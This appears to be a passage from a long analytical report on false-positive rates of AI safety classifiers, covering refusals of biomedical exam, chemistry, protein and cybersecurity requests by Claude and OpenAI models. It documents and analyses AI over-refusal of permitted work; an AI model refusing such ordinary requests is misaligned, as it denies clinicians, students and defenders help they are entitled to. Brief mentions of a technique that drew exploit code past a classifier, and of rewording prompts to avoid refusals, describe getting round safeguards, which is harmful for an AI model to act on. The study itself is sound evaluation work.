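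The paper gives no false-positive rate for chemistry, biology or any other specialist field. It doesn't repeat the GPQA test, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell from it whether the 26% has gone up or down. It reports only that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, apparently in comparison with the separate classifiers, even though the team had set all the thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat. This bias could also affect the final decision, because the probe's score carries more than half the weight. If the probe scores a chemist's harmless question too high, the larger classifier has to score it lower to keep the combined score below the threshold.

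### How an average hides a group

A classifier's overall false-positive rate is the sum, over all groups of users, of each group's share of the harmless traffic multiplied by its own false-positive rate:

overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate of group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate of group 2) + …

Suppose graduate-level chemistry questions make up 0.1% of traffic and the classifier flags 26% of them. They would add 0.1% × 26% = 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. If the classifier stopped flagging them, an overall rate of 0.38% would fall to about 0.35%, a drop well within the margin of error of the 2025 measurement.

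A group's false-alarm rate can be no higher than the overall rate divided by the group's share of traffic. If the overall rate is 0.05%, a group that sends 1% of the traffic can have a rate of at most 5%, and a group that sends 0.1% can have a rate of up to 50%. A group that sends 0.05% or less could have everything it asks blocked. An average this low therefore rules out a high rate for large groups, such as programmers, but not for small ones, such as virologists.

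The average can also improve without helping the group. If the overall rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05% while the classifier went on flagging 26% of graduate chemistry questions, those questions would still add 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. Their share of all false positives would rise from about 7% to more than half. The developer could truthfully announce that it had cut false positives by 87%, but the chemists would notice no difference. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that it had reduced false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and twofold since May, but a user in a small field can't learn much from ratios like these.

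The 3.4 points on WildChat and the 26% on GPQA are rates for kinds of question, and a given chemist's rate depends on the mix of questions they ask. Chemists also write emails, fix code and look up melting points, and few of their questions resemble GPQA's, so the 26% does not mean that Claude blocked a quarter of what chemists asked in 2025. A rate for chemists as a group would require a sample of their actual questions, which neither paper has.

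### Requests, sessions and users

If each request has a probability *p* of a false positive and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| False-positive rate per request | At least one in 10 requests | At least one in 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

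At a 1% error rate, someone who sends 50 requests in an afternoon has a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. Sessions of that length are common when Claude works as an agent, because each step of a programming or research task can be a separate request.

Real errors are not independent, however. Anthropic warns that if users switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback, the safeguards may trigger again as long as the original request is still in the conversation. Some sessions also stay on a sensitive topic throughout, while others never touch one. For a given average rate, this clustering means fewer sessions contain a block than the table shows, but the affected sessions contain more of them. For example, a biologist may get five blocks in a row while nineteen other people get none.

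The published figures use different units, which makes them very hard to compare:

- **Per query:** the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++.
- **Per conversation:** the 0.38 points on Claude.ai and the 3.4 points on WildChat chemistry.
- **Per exam question:** the 1.50% on MMLU and the 26.05% on GPQA.
- **Per session:** the figure of under 5% that Anthropic gave for Fable 5.
- **Per benchmark task:** the roughly 8% of tasks on which Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports.

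Readers can't convert one unit into another without knowing how long the sessions were and how strongly the errors clustered. If requests were independent, a rate of 5% per session would be about 0.5% per request with ten requests per session, and about 0.1% with fifty. Similarly, 0.38% per conversation would be about 0.08% per message if conversations averaged five messages, so the change of unit alone could produce much of the apparent improvement between the two papers. The figure for Fable 5 also differs in scope, because it includes correct flags and more kinds of harm.

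None of these figures is per user, the most useful unit for finding out who bears the errors. If a classifier wrongly blocks 500 of a million harmless queries (0.05%), those blocks could fall on 500 people once each, most of whom would just rephrase, or on ten people fifty times each, who would find the assistant nearly useless. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by counting blocks per account over a month, without knowing anyone's profession.

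## Clinicians, biologists and science students

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, yet by Anthropic's count the safeguards triggered in under 5% of all sessions. Most sessions had nothing to do with biology, so the overall rate was far lower than the rate for people who asked about it, from virologists to patients trying to understand a blood test.

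Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this might no longer be enough, because well-funded attackers might use the models for risky research and the models could now do real scientific work. As an example, it described a test in which the model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The model did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained it for this task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

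That is a good reason to block questions about designing viruses, but not questions about how muscles recover after exercise, which the launch filter also caught. News readers could easily have missed how broad the filter was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would hand off "certain" cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests, while Anthropic's announcement said "most" requests in biology and chemistry. The filter also caught requests to write software. Patro's plan to port a genomics program fell back to Opus 4.8, and Patro concluded that Fable 5 was not useful for research-level tasks in computer science.

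### Exam questions at launch

Exam questions are convenient for testing a classifier like this because they are harmless and already sorted by subject. In the June test published pseudonymously on seconds0.pages.dev, Fable 5 blocked every high-school biology question and most questions in virology, college chemistry and college medicine. The test had only 15 questions per subject, so the 95% confidence intervals for the block rates are wide: 80–100% for high-school biology, 48–89% for virology, 36–80% for chemistry and 30–75% for medicine. Computer security had no blocks in 15 questions, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 20%. Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics together had no blocks in 45 questions, which gives an upper limit of about 8%.

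The intervals also assume a random sample, but the test used the first 15 questions in each subject's file. The broad result is still fairly secure. Fable 5 blocked 32 of 45 questions across high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine (interval 57–82%). Two of the blocked questions were about how infrared spectroscopy reveals the structure of organic molecules and how long muscles take to rebuild their phosphocreatine, a short-term energy store, after intense exercise.

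The author's main caveat is that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time, so the rates describe one configuration on one occasion.

The testing company Vals AI found much the same pattern. It reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by almost 38 points when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, so it must have refused at least that share of the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many more subjects, it refused 9%.

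### Medical exams and rare diseases

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from July, tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 6,845 questions from eight biomedical benchmarks. It recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Content | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
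| PathVQA | images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | questions about research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | specialist board exams | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | specialist exams with clinical images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | radiology images | 0 of 429 |

On the four text benchmarks, none of the other three models refused more than 0.4% of the questions.

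Most of the refused questions were not hard. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, counting refusals as misses, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, but its raw score was 79.7%, compared with 95.0% for Opus 4.8. A hospital comparing raw scores would have concluded that the newer model knew less medicine.

The PubMedQA refusals are particularly hard to justify on safety grounds. Each question comes with the abstract of a published paper, and the model answers "yes, no, or maybe" from that abstract alone, which seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

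Refusal rates varied widely by medical specialty. Fable 5 refused none of the 429 radiology questions but about four in ten questions about tissue images, which pathologists work with daily. Okonkwo and colleagues looked for a pattern in the refused tissue questions and found none. Some were about disease processes, while others required only a description of the image.

Students also fared worse than practising doctors. Of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3% came from Step 1, the part of the licensing exam that covers basic science and that most students take before their main clinical training. Only 45.1% of the questions it answered came from Step 1. These percentages imply that it refused about 205 of the 679 Step 1 questions (30%) but only about 17 of the 594 from the later, clinical steps (3%). The split was almost the same for the MedXpertQA image questions, where it refused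 about 20 of 70 basic-science questions (29%) and 12 of 330 others (4%). Many of the refused image questions described a patient but tested basic science, such as antibody structure or how a drug binds to its receptor.

#### Classifier blocks or the model's own refusals?

The refusals were probably classifier blocks. On the MedXpertQA text questions, 266 of the 305 refusals contained no text at all, as happens when a classifier stops a request before the model starts to answer. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that broke off, which suggests that an output classifier stopped them. Okonkwo and colleagues were less sure. They noted that Anthropic's example of dangerous biology was the design of viral shells, which has little in common with a licensing exam. They reasoned that either the classifier was acting far outside its stated scope or an undisclosed safeguard was responsible.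 But Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, which easily covers a licensing exam's basic-science questions. Okonkwo and colleagues also took the absence of any fallback answers as evidence against the documented mechanism, although developers using the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic said the classifier was meant to stop almost all biology, so it is surprising that it allowed 97% of the clinical questions on MedQA. Anthropic may not have counted patient care as biology, or the classifier may have learned to score it lower.

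#### The rare-disease refusals

RareBench is the exception, because its questions are clinical and Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122. Each prompt described the model as a decision support system "assisting a specialist physician", listed a patient's symptoms and asked for ten possible diagnoses. When the team reworded the 1,115 refused cases more plainly, without mentioning a physician or a rare disease, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

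The paper also gives refusal rates for the four collections of cases that make up RareBench, and it attributes them to the original prompt. That must be an error. The original prompt left only seven cases unrefused, too few for a refusal rate of 48.8% in a collection of 82. The four collections also add up to 1,115 cases, not 1,122, and the rates imply 1,011 refusals in all, exactly the number from the second run. So the rates describe what happened after the rewording:

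| Collection | Refused at first | Still refused after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 (99.7%) |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 (85.4%) |
| MME | 40 | 34 (85.0%) |
| HMS | 82 | 40 (48.8%) |
| Total | 1,115 | 1,011 (90.7%) |

The wording probably mattered more than Okonkwo and colleagues concluded. They judged that the type of disease mattered most and the wording little, since only 9.3% of cases changed. But with the original wording Fable 5 refused nearly everything, whatever the disease, and repeating that prompt would have turned only about seven refusals into answers by chance. The new wording therefore probably accounts for most of the 104 cases that were answered, though its effect depended heavily on the disease. Rewording got answers for about half of the HMS collection, mostly for autoimmune diseases in adults, such as lupus. It got answers for only two of the 624 cases in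 RAMEDIS, where the refused cases were mostly inborn metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. A rheumatologist who dropped the professional language would have had a fair chance of an answer, while a paediatrician treating metabolic disease would have had almost none.

The correction also weakens the paper's claim that the rare-disease refusals and the exam refusals are separate phenomena. Okonkwo and colleagues based that claim partly on finding that Fable 5 refused RareBench cases almost equally often whether they centred on biological mechanisms or on symptoms (100.0% and 99.4%). But when a model refuses almost everything, the two rates can't differ much. One cause might explain both patterns. Doctors describe metabolic disorders largely in terms of abnormal chemistry, so a classifier may treat a list of those symptoms like the basic science in Step 1. That is only a guess,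 and the classifier was also erratic. Of three patients with Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, Fable 5 answered for two and refused the third.

### The August revision

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in its own apps and developer platform on August 6, 2026, and planned to replace it later on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. It generated new training data from the rewritten constitution, which experts inside and outside the company had commented on. Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier also lets more harmful requests through.

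Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks for people interpreting lab results, reading about symptoms or studying biology, and expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. If biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, as Anthropic reported, and the mix of questions stayed the same, then Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer about 85% of the biology requests blocked at launch just two months later.

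When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, however, it described the figure more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is right, the drop across all biology would be smaller, because research questions still triggered the fallback.

Neither version gives a false-positive rate. If refusals on MedQA fell by 85%, they would drop from 17.4% to about 2.6%, low enough that many students would rarely notice. If blocks on high-school biology fell from 100% by the same proportion, 15% would remain, and a teacher preparing a twenty-question worksheet would still have about three questions blocked. But there is no reason to expect the same reduction on every kind of question, and no outside group appears to have repeated either test on the revised classifier. The Next Web's *'Access versus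 catastrophe'* quoted an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", which indicates the model's reputation but not its error rate.

Professional biologists gained much less. Virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The same is true of Fable 5.2, the current version. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds drug design to the blocked topics and says that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries may fall back to another model, now Opus 5. Vetted researchers can apply for a less restricted model.

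The blocked fields include some where the models are most useful. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, a common first step in making a drug. Nearly half of the designs worked, while the company says 10–15% is typical. This explains why biologists want access and why Anthropic is wary of giving it to everyone.

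Biologists who use the API may also have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, and notes that its false-positive rates are lower in biology. Those rates don't count dual-use requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, so a vaccine researcher could still be blocked often and charged each time.

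Anthropic's benchmark results for Fable 5.2 don't show how often the safeguards affect scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Fable 5.2, the public model, with Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of it, on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference well within the test's margin of error. But the test covers more than biology, and on earlier Fable models a fallback model completed most of the blocked tasks, which would keep many blocks from lowering the score. The page gives a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

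### Chemistry and protein tasks

Exam questions only roughly resemble what working scientists ask. Two studies from 2026 used tasks closer to laboratory work, but neither cleanly separates classifier blocks from the assistant's own refusals.

In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested 13 models for Onepot AI, a company that automates chemical synthesis. One part of the benchmark has 800 basic questions about molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has or how much it weighs. Fable 5 refused 38 of them at low reasoning effort, 60 at medium and 75 at high. Most of the refusals concerned biologics, which are large biological molecules and made up a fifth of the set. At high effort, passing the refused questions to Opus 5 raised the score on biologics from 60% to 95%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least a third of the biologics questions. A classifier would produce this pattern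 if it treated a long biological structure as a sign of molecular design, even when the user only wanted the molecule's weight.

Another part of the benchmark consists of requests for ways to synthesise 282 compounds. Fifty are harmless, and the rest include explosives, poisons, controlled drugs, chemical weapons and substances banned in sport. The table gives the results at high reasoning effort. "Cut off" means the response ended in a refusal after revealing some of the chemistry. The columns use slightly different totals, so the first two do not simply add up.

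| Model | Harmless compounds refused | Harmless compounds cut off | Other compounds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 96% | 14% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 11% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5 refused 9 percentage points more of the requests about restricted and hazardous compounds than GPT-5.5 did, and 32 points more of those about harmless ones. At low effort, it refused fewer harmless requests outright (26%) but cut off far more answers part-way (32%). Counting both refusals and cut-off answers, about 40% to 50% of harmless requests failed at every effort level.

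Fable 5's caution did help on a separate list of 201 designer drugs, many of them close relatives of banned substances. It refused about 85%, and Wang and colleagues ranked it first for combining such refusals with help on harmless compounds. GPT-5.5 did much worse on this list than on well-known substances, perhaps because it relied partly on recognising familiar names and structures. The ranking somewhat overstates Fable 5's performance, though, because the list includes peptides and other enhancement compounds that are not controlled substances, and the scoring treats refusing them as correct. Fable 5 refused every peptide, while GPT-5.5 refused none.

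Wang and colleagues count a response as refused if either the assistant declined or the provider's safety system ended it. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 refused none of the harmless compounds, which suggests that Fable 5's classifiers caused its refusals, but Fable 5 also has a different underlying model, which might decline more on its own. The paper appeared in August 2026, around the time Anthropic revised the biology classifier, so its results may describe the classifier's launch version.

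Other Claude models also had trouble with proteins. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three of them to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, a task that a biosecurity team might well want to automate. They used 362 harmless sequences and 482 that stood in for toxins.

| Model | Declined to judge a harmless sequence | Declined to judge a toxin stand-in |
|---|---|---|
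| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 of 362 (38%) | 399 of 482 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 of 362 (7%) | 368 of 482 (76%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 362 | 0 of 482 |

Haiku 4.5 judged every sequence, but it also passed all 482 toxin stand-ins as safe. Opus 4.8 refused almost as large a share of the toxin stand-ins as Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. So at least some of Sonnet 5's false alarms did not result from greater caution about toxins.

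Ali and colleagues record these results as refusals to engage and do not attribute them to a classifier. In an earlier run, Anthropic's usage-policy filter had blocked the Opus requests, so some of the later refusals may also have been blocks. The rates also seem to vary between runs. Opus 4.8 declined 24 of the 362 harmless sequences in the larger run, but failed to give a verdict on 18 of 100 when the team tested that subset separately.

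## Security professionals

People who defend computer systems use much the same words, tools and code as people who attack them. An analyst removing malware from a network has to know how it survives a restart, and so does anyone writing malware. A programmer who fixes a flaw often writes a short program that triggers it, to check that the fix works. An attacker can turn that program into an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in.

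Defenders sometimes need to include real attack code in their requests. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to reconstruct the break-in by giving leading commercial models a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit payloads, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable.

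Whether security work is legitimate often depends on permission, which the text of a request can't prove. Someone a company pays to break into its network may use the same commands as a criminal who breaks in without the company's agreement.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each request on five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex it is. Most of these fit the rule for setting thresholds. How often legitimate users need a request affects *p*, the probability that it is harmful. The two attack properties affect *H*, the damage from missing a harmful request, and the benefit to defenders affects *C*, the damage from wrongly blocking a legitimate one. *C* can be unusually high in security,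 because a defender who gets no help may leave a system open to attack.

### Anthropic's four categories

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware; self-spreading malware | block |
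| High-risk dual use | penetration testing; developing exploits | block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | debugging; log analysis | allow |

Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, fall into the high-risk category. Anthropic acknowledges that such work is "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals", but intends to block it until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts. These blocks result from policy rather than classifier error, so a more accurate classifier would block penetration testers more reliably.

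Safety classifiers mistakenly block programmers debugging code and analysts reading logs. Anthropic says its classifiers are not intended to stop benign work and that any such blocks are likely to be false positives from the safety margin. If Anthropic's classifiers blocked Hugging Face's log analysis, the block was a mistake by Anthropic's own standard.

It is sometimes hard to tell from the text alone which category a request falls into. Anthropic prohibits debugging malware but counts reverse-engineering it (working out what it does) as benign, although both tasks may start from the same file. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models could easily find it and high-risk otherwise, but it's difficult to know how hard a flaw is to find before someone has found it.

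The categories also determine what counts as a good test result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes high-risk dual use among the harmful requests that the classifiers should catch, and they caught practically all of these requests. This helps block ransomware, but it also means that the classifiers stopped practically every request of the kind penetration testers make. In Anthropic's tests of offensive skill, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, its fallback model.

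### Refusals at a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers authorise everything the students do to defend those systems, so every refusal denied help to a legitimate user.

The study measures the assistants' own refusals, not blocks by a separate classifier. The team searched the models' answers for typical refusal phrases and counted both flat refusals and vague or evasive answers. All three models date from 2024, before Anthropic deployed its first constitutional classifier.

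| Conversations | Refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

Attack-related words nearly tripled the refusal rate, but they can't explain most of the refusals. The refusal rate was 12.2% overall and 11.2% for prompts without such words, which implies that only about one prompt in twenty contained them. So about 255 of the 291 refusals must have been of prompts with no attack-related words.

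Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the assistants would refuse. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based on attack-related words and statements of authorisation together scored only 0.572. Those based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole prompt as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The team concluded that the assistants were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful content rather than to particular words. A classifier trained on examples of attacks could easily do the same, though this study can't show that any classifier does.

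Refusals also varied by task. The assistants refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis, which commercial safeguards blocked for Hugging Face in 2026. This difference may be because the students pasted in less attack code, or because today's classifiers are more sensitive to it than the 2024 assistants were.

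#### Does it help to state one's authorisation?

Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the exercise was authorised, got refused more often than those who didn't. Among prompts with attack-related words, the assistants refused 50.0% of those with such a statement and 28.7% of those without. The 50.0% is weak evidence, though, because the published percentages imply that it probably represents only about five refusals in about ten prompts.

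The comparison across all prompts (21.8% against 11.6%) is more reliable, but students may have been more likely to mention their authorisation when asking for something that sounded dangerous. To address this, Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused prompts to leave out the statement, and the group's refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of only about ten refusals. Some of those prompts might have been answered on a second try even without rewording, since assistants don't always respond in the same way. The study gives defenders no reason to expect that stating their authorisation will help, but it doesn't firmly establish that doing so makes refusals more likely.

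Campbell and colleagues suggest that the assistants may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. They consider this a failure and want models to take authorisation into account. But if attackers make the claim more often than defenders do, it is evidence of harm. Developers also have reason not to train models to believe it. Anthropic's system card lists as a weakness of Mythos 5.1 that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 does. A developer that wants to help authorised users without helping impostors has to check users' identities outside the conversation, as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber do.

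### Complaints about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

Complaints about Anthropic's classifiers increased after it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises an investigation by The Register, a technology news site, into reports that Claude Code users had filed on GitHub. In April, users filed more than 30 reports that the system had flagged harmless content as a policy violation, far more than in October 2025. The flagged content included ordinary software development, teaching material for a cybersecurity lab and, in one complaint, prompts in Russian. Some users said the system did not apply their approved exemptions for security work when they used the API.

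Thirty complaints can't establish a false-positive rate. The number of complaints depends on how many people use the product and how many of them report a block, and both may have changed over those six months. The complaints are better evidence of which kinds of requests trigger the classifier.

One of the oddest reports appeared on the forum of Cursor, a code editor. According to *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), the system blocked requests to change a flag from true to false, to reverse a test's expected result, and to write "Hello, world!". The blocks became more frequent even when the user repeated the same prompt. Since nothing in these requests sounds dangerous, the classifier was probably reacting to something else it had received, such as the open file or the earlier conversation. The user also entered the model's identifier as "claude-opus-4-5", so the model may not have been Opus 4.7.

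Well-known specialists objected to Fable 5 in June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic added the cyber classifiers because the underlying model could seriously help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade magazine CSO that routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics had all gone to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Incident response is on the list of benign uses that Anthropic published in July, so at least some of these blocks were false positives.

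CSO inferred that the classifiers might be flagging anything related to cybersecurity instead of separating harmless requests from malicious ones. But Fable 5 answered all the computer-security questions in the June test of exam questions, and a filter that broad would have blocked most of them. More likely, the classifiers let textbook questions through and reacted to the logs, commands and code that security staff work with. This would also fit the complaint from IBM's Valentina Palmiotti about a blocked request to read a blog post, if the post contained attack code.

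### The July classifier

The classifier Anthropic introduced when it brought back Fable 5 on July 1 was probably worse for programmers. The company had trained it to block the technique reported by Amazon's researchers, which in one case got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It described what the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

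Anthropic tightened the classifier against something it considered nearly harmless, and it did not say how many more false positives programmers should expect. Debugging is much more common than penetration testing, so even a small rise in false positives on debugging could affect many people who don't consider themselves security professionals.

### Why interventions fell in September

Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a large improvement. On the same page, Anthropic describes it both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session for the average Claude Code user. These are different quantities, since interventions include correct blocks. The second figure is easier to interpret because it is measured per session and for a specific product. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported more cautiously that "some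 users" could see a drop of that size.

Part of the drop came from the policy change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities, but only in source code, which Opus 5 users could already search. The classifiers still redirect penetration testing and block searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic regards as more typical of attackers, who often don't have the source code.

The classifiers also made fewer mistakes on defensive work, which Anthropic had never meant to block. The company sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the gap with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

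Anthropic has not said how much of the 60% drop came from each change, and the figure fits very different splits. Suppose that Fable 5 intervened 100 times and Fable 5.1 intervened 40 times over the same number of sessions. If 20 of the original 100 interventions were for searches of source code that Anthropic now allows, the classifiers must have stopped flagging 40 of the other 80, which would be a big gain in precision. If 50 were for such searches, the classifiers stopped flagging only 10 of the other 50.

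The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. When Anthropic wanted to block some searches for vulnerabilities, its safety margin had to cover similar-looking requests, such as patching a known flaw. Once it allowed those searches, it no longer needed that part of the margin. Anthropic says the revised policy enabled it to reduce false positives on benign work, so some of the apparent improvement in precision probably comes from the policy change.

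Some of the improvement may just reverse July's increase in false positives, because Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", presumably the stricter classifier from July. However, the system card says that Fable 5.1 also produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

Defenders were still running into blocks in November. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in their own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on November 12 expressly permits people to test systems they own, and it states that a block doesn't in itself mean the user broke a rule. The developer didn't say which model was involved. On Fable 5.1 or Opus 5,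 a block on searching source code for vulnerabilities would have been a false positive, but an older model might have had a stricter policy.

### OpenAI's cyber safeguards

OpenAI has had similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, found dozens of reports of false positives on the tool's GitHub page. When a classifier flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, the system passed it to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* had warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI calibrated the safeguards. The company's *Cyber Safety* predicted that they would affect only "a very small portion of traffic". Security work is itself a small portion of traffic, so both statements could be true.

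The safeguards became much stricter with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Its two larger versions, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes, much as Anthropic's probes do, and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI admits that the stricter safeguards can cause friction for harmless users. When a request needs extra safety checks, OpenAI may tell the user that they can take time and offer to retry with a faster but less capable model.

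The tenfold increase is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, which OpenAI does not appear to have published for any of these safeguards. If traffic was similar, the older safeguards stopped at most a tenth of what OpenAI now calls potentially harmful activity. The new ones may be catching attacks that the old ones missed, or they may be blocking dual-use requests that OpenAI used to allow. The second change would affect defenders far more often than the first. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, though it gave no numbers.

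OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completes 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% without the separate cyber safeguards, an option open to vetted users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often, completes 95.0%.

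Removing the classifiers makes almost no difference for this kind of work, because the assistant declines nearly everything anyway, so a penetration tester needs a differently trained model. The result may not apply to debugging or log analysis, which an assistant is much less likely to refuse without a classifier. OpenAI says that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and recommends the version of Sol without those safeguards to most defenders, including those who analyse malware or respond to incidents.

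## Fiction writers, dialect speakers and people writing about identity

A novelist describing a murder uses many of the same words as someone planning one. Safety classifiers often react to those words, or to themes such as sex, violence and religion, regardless of how the text uses them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), illustrates this with sentences from HateCheck, a public test for hate-speech detectors. "We fought hard for queer rights" expresses solidarity, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an insult, but a detector that reacts to the word "queer" will treat them alike.

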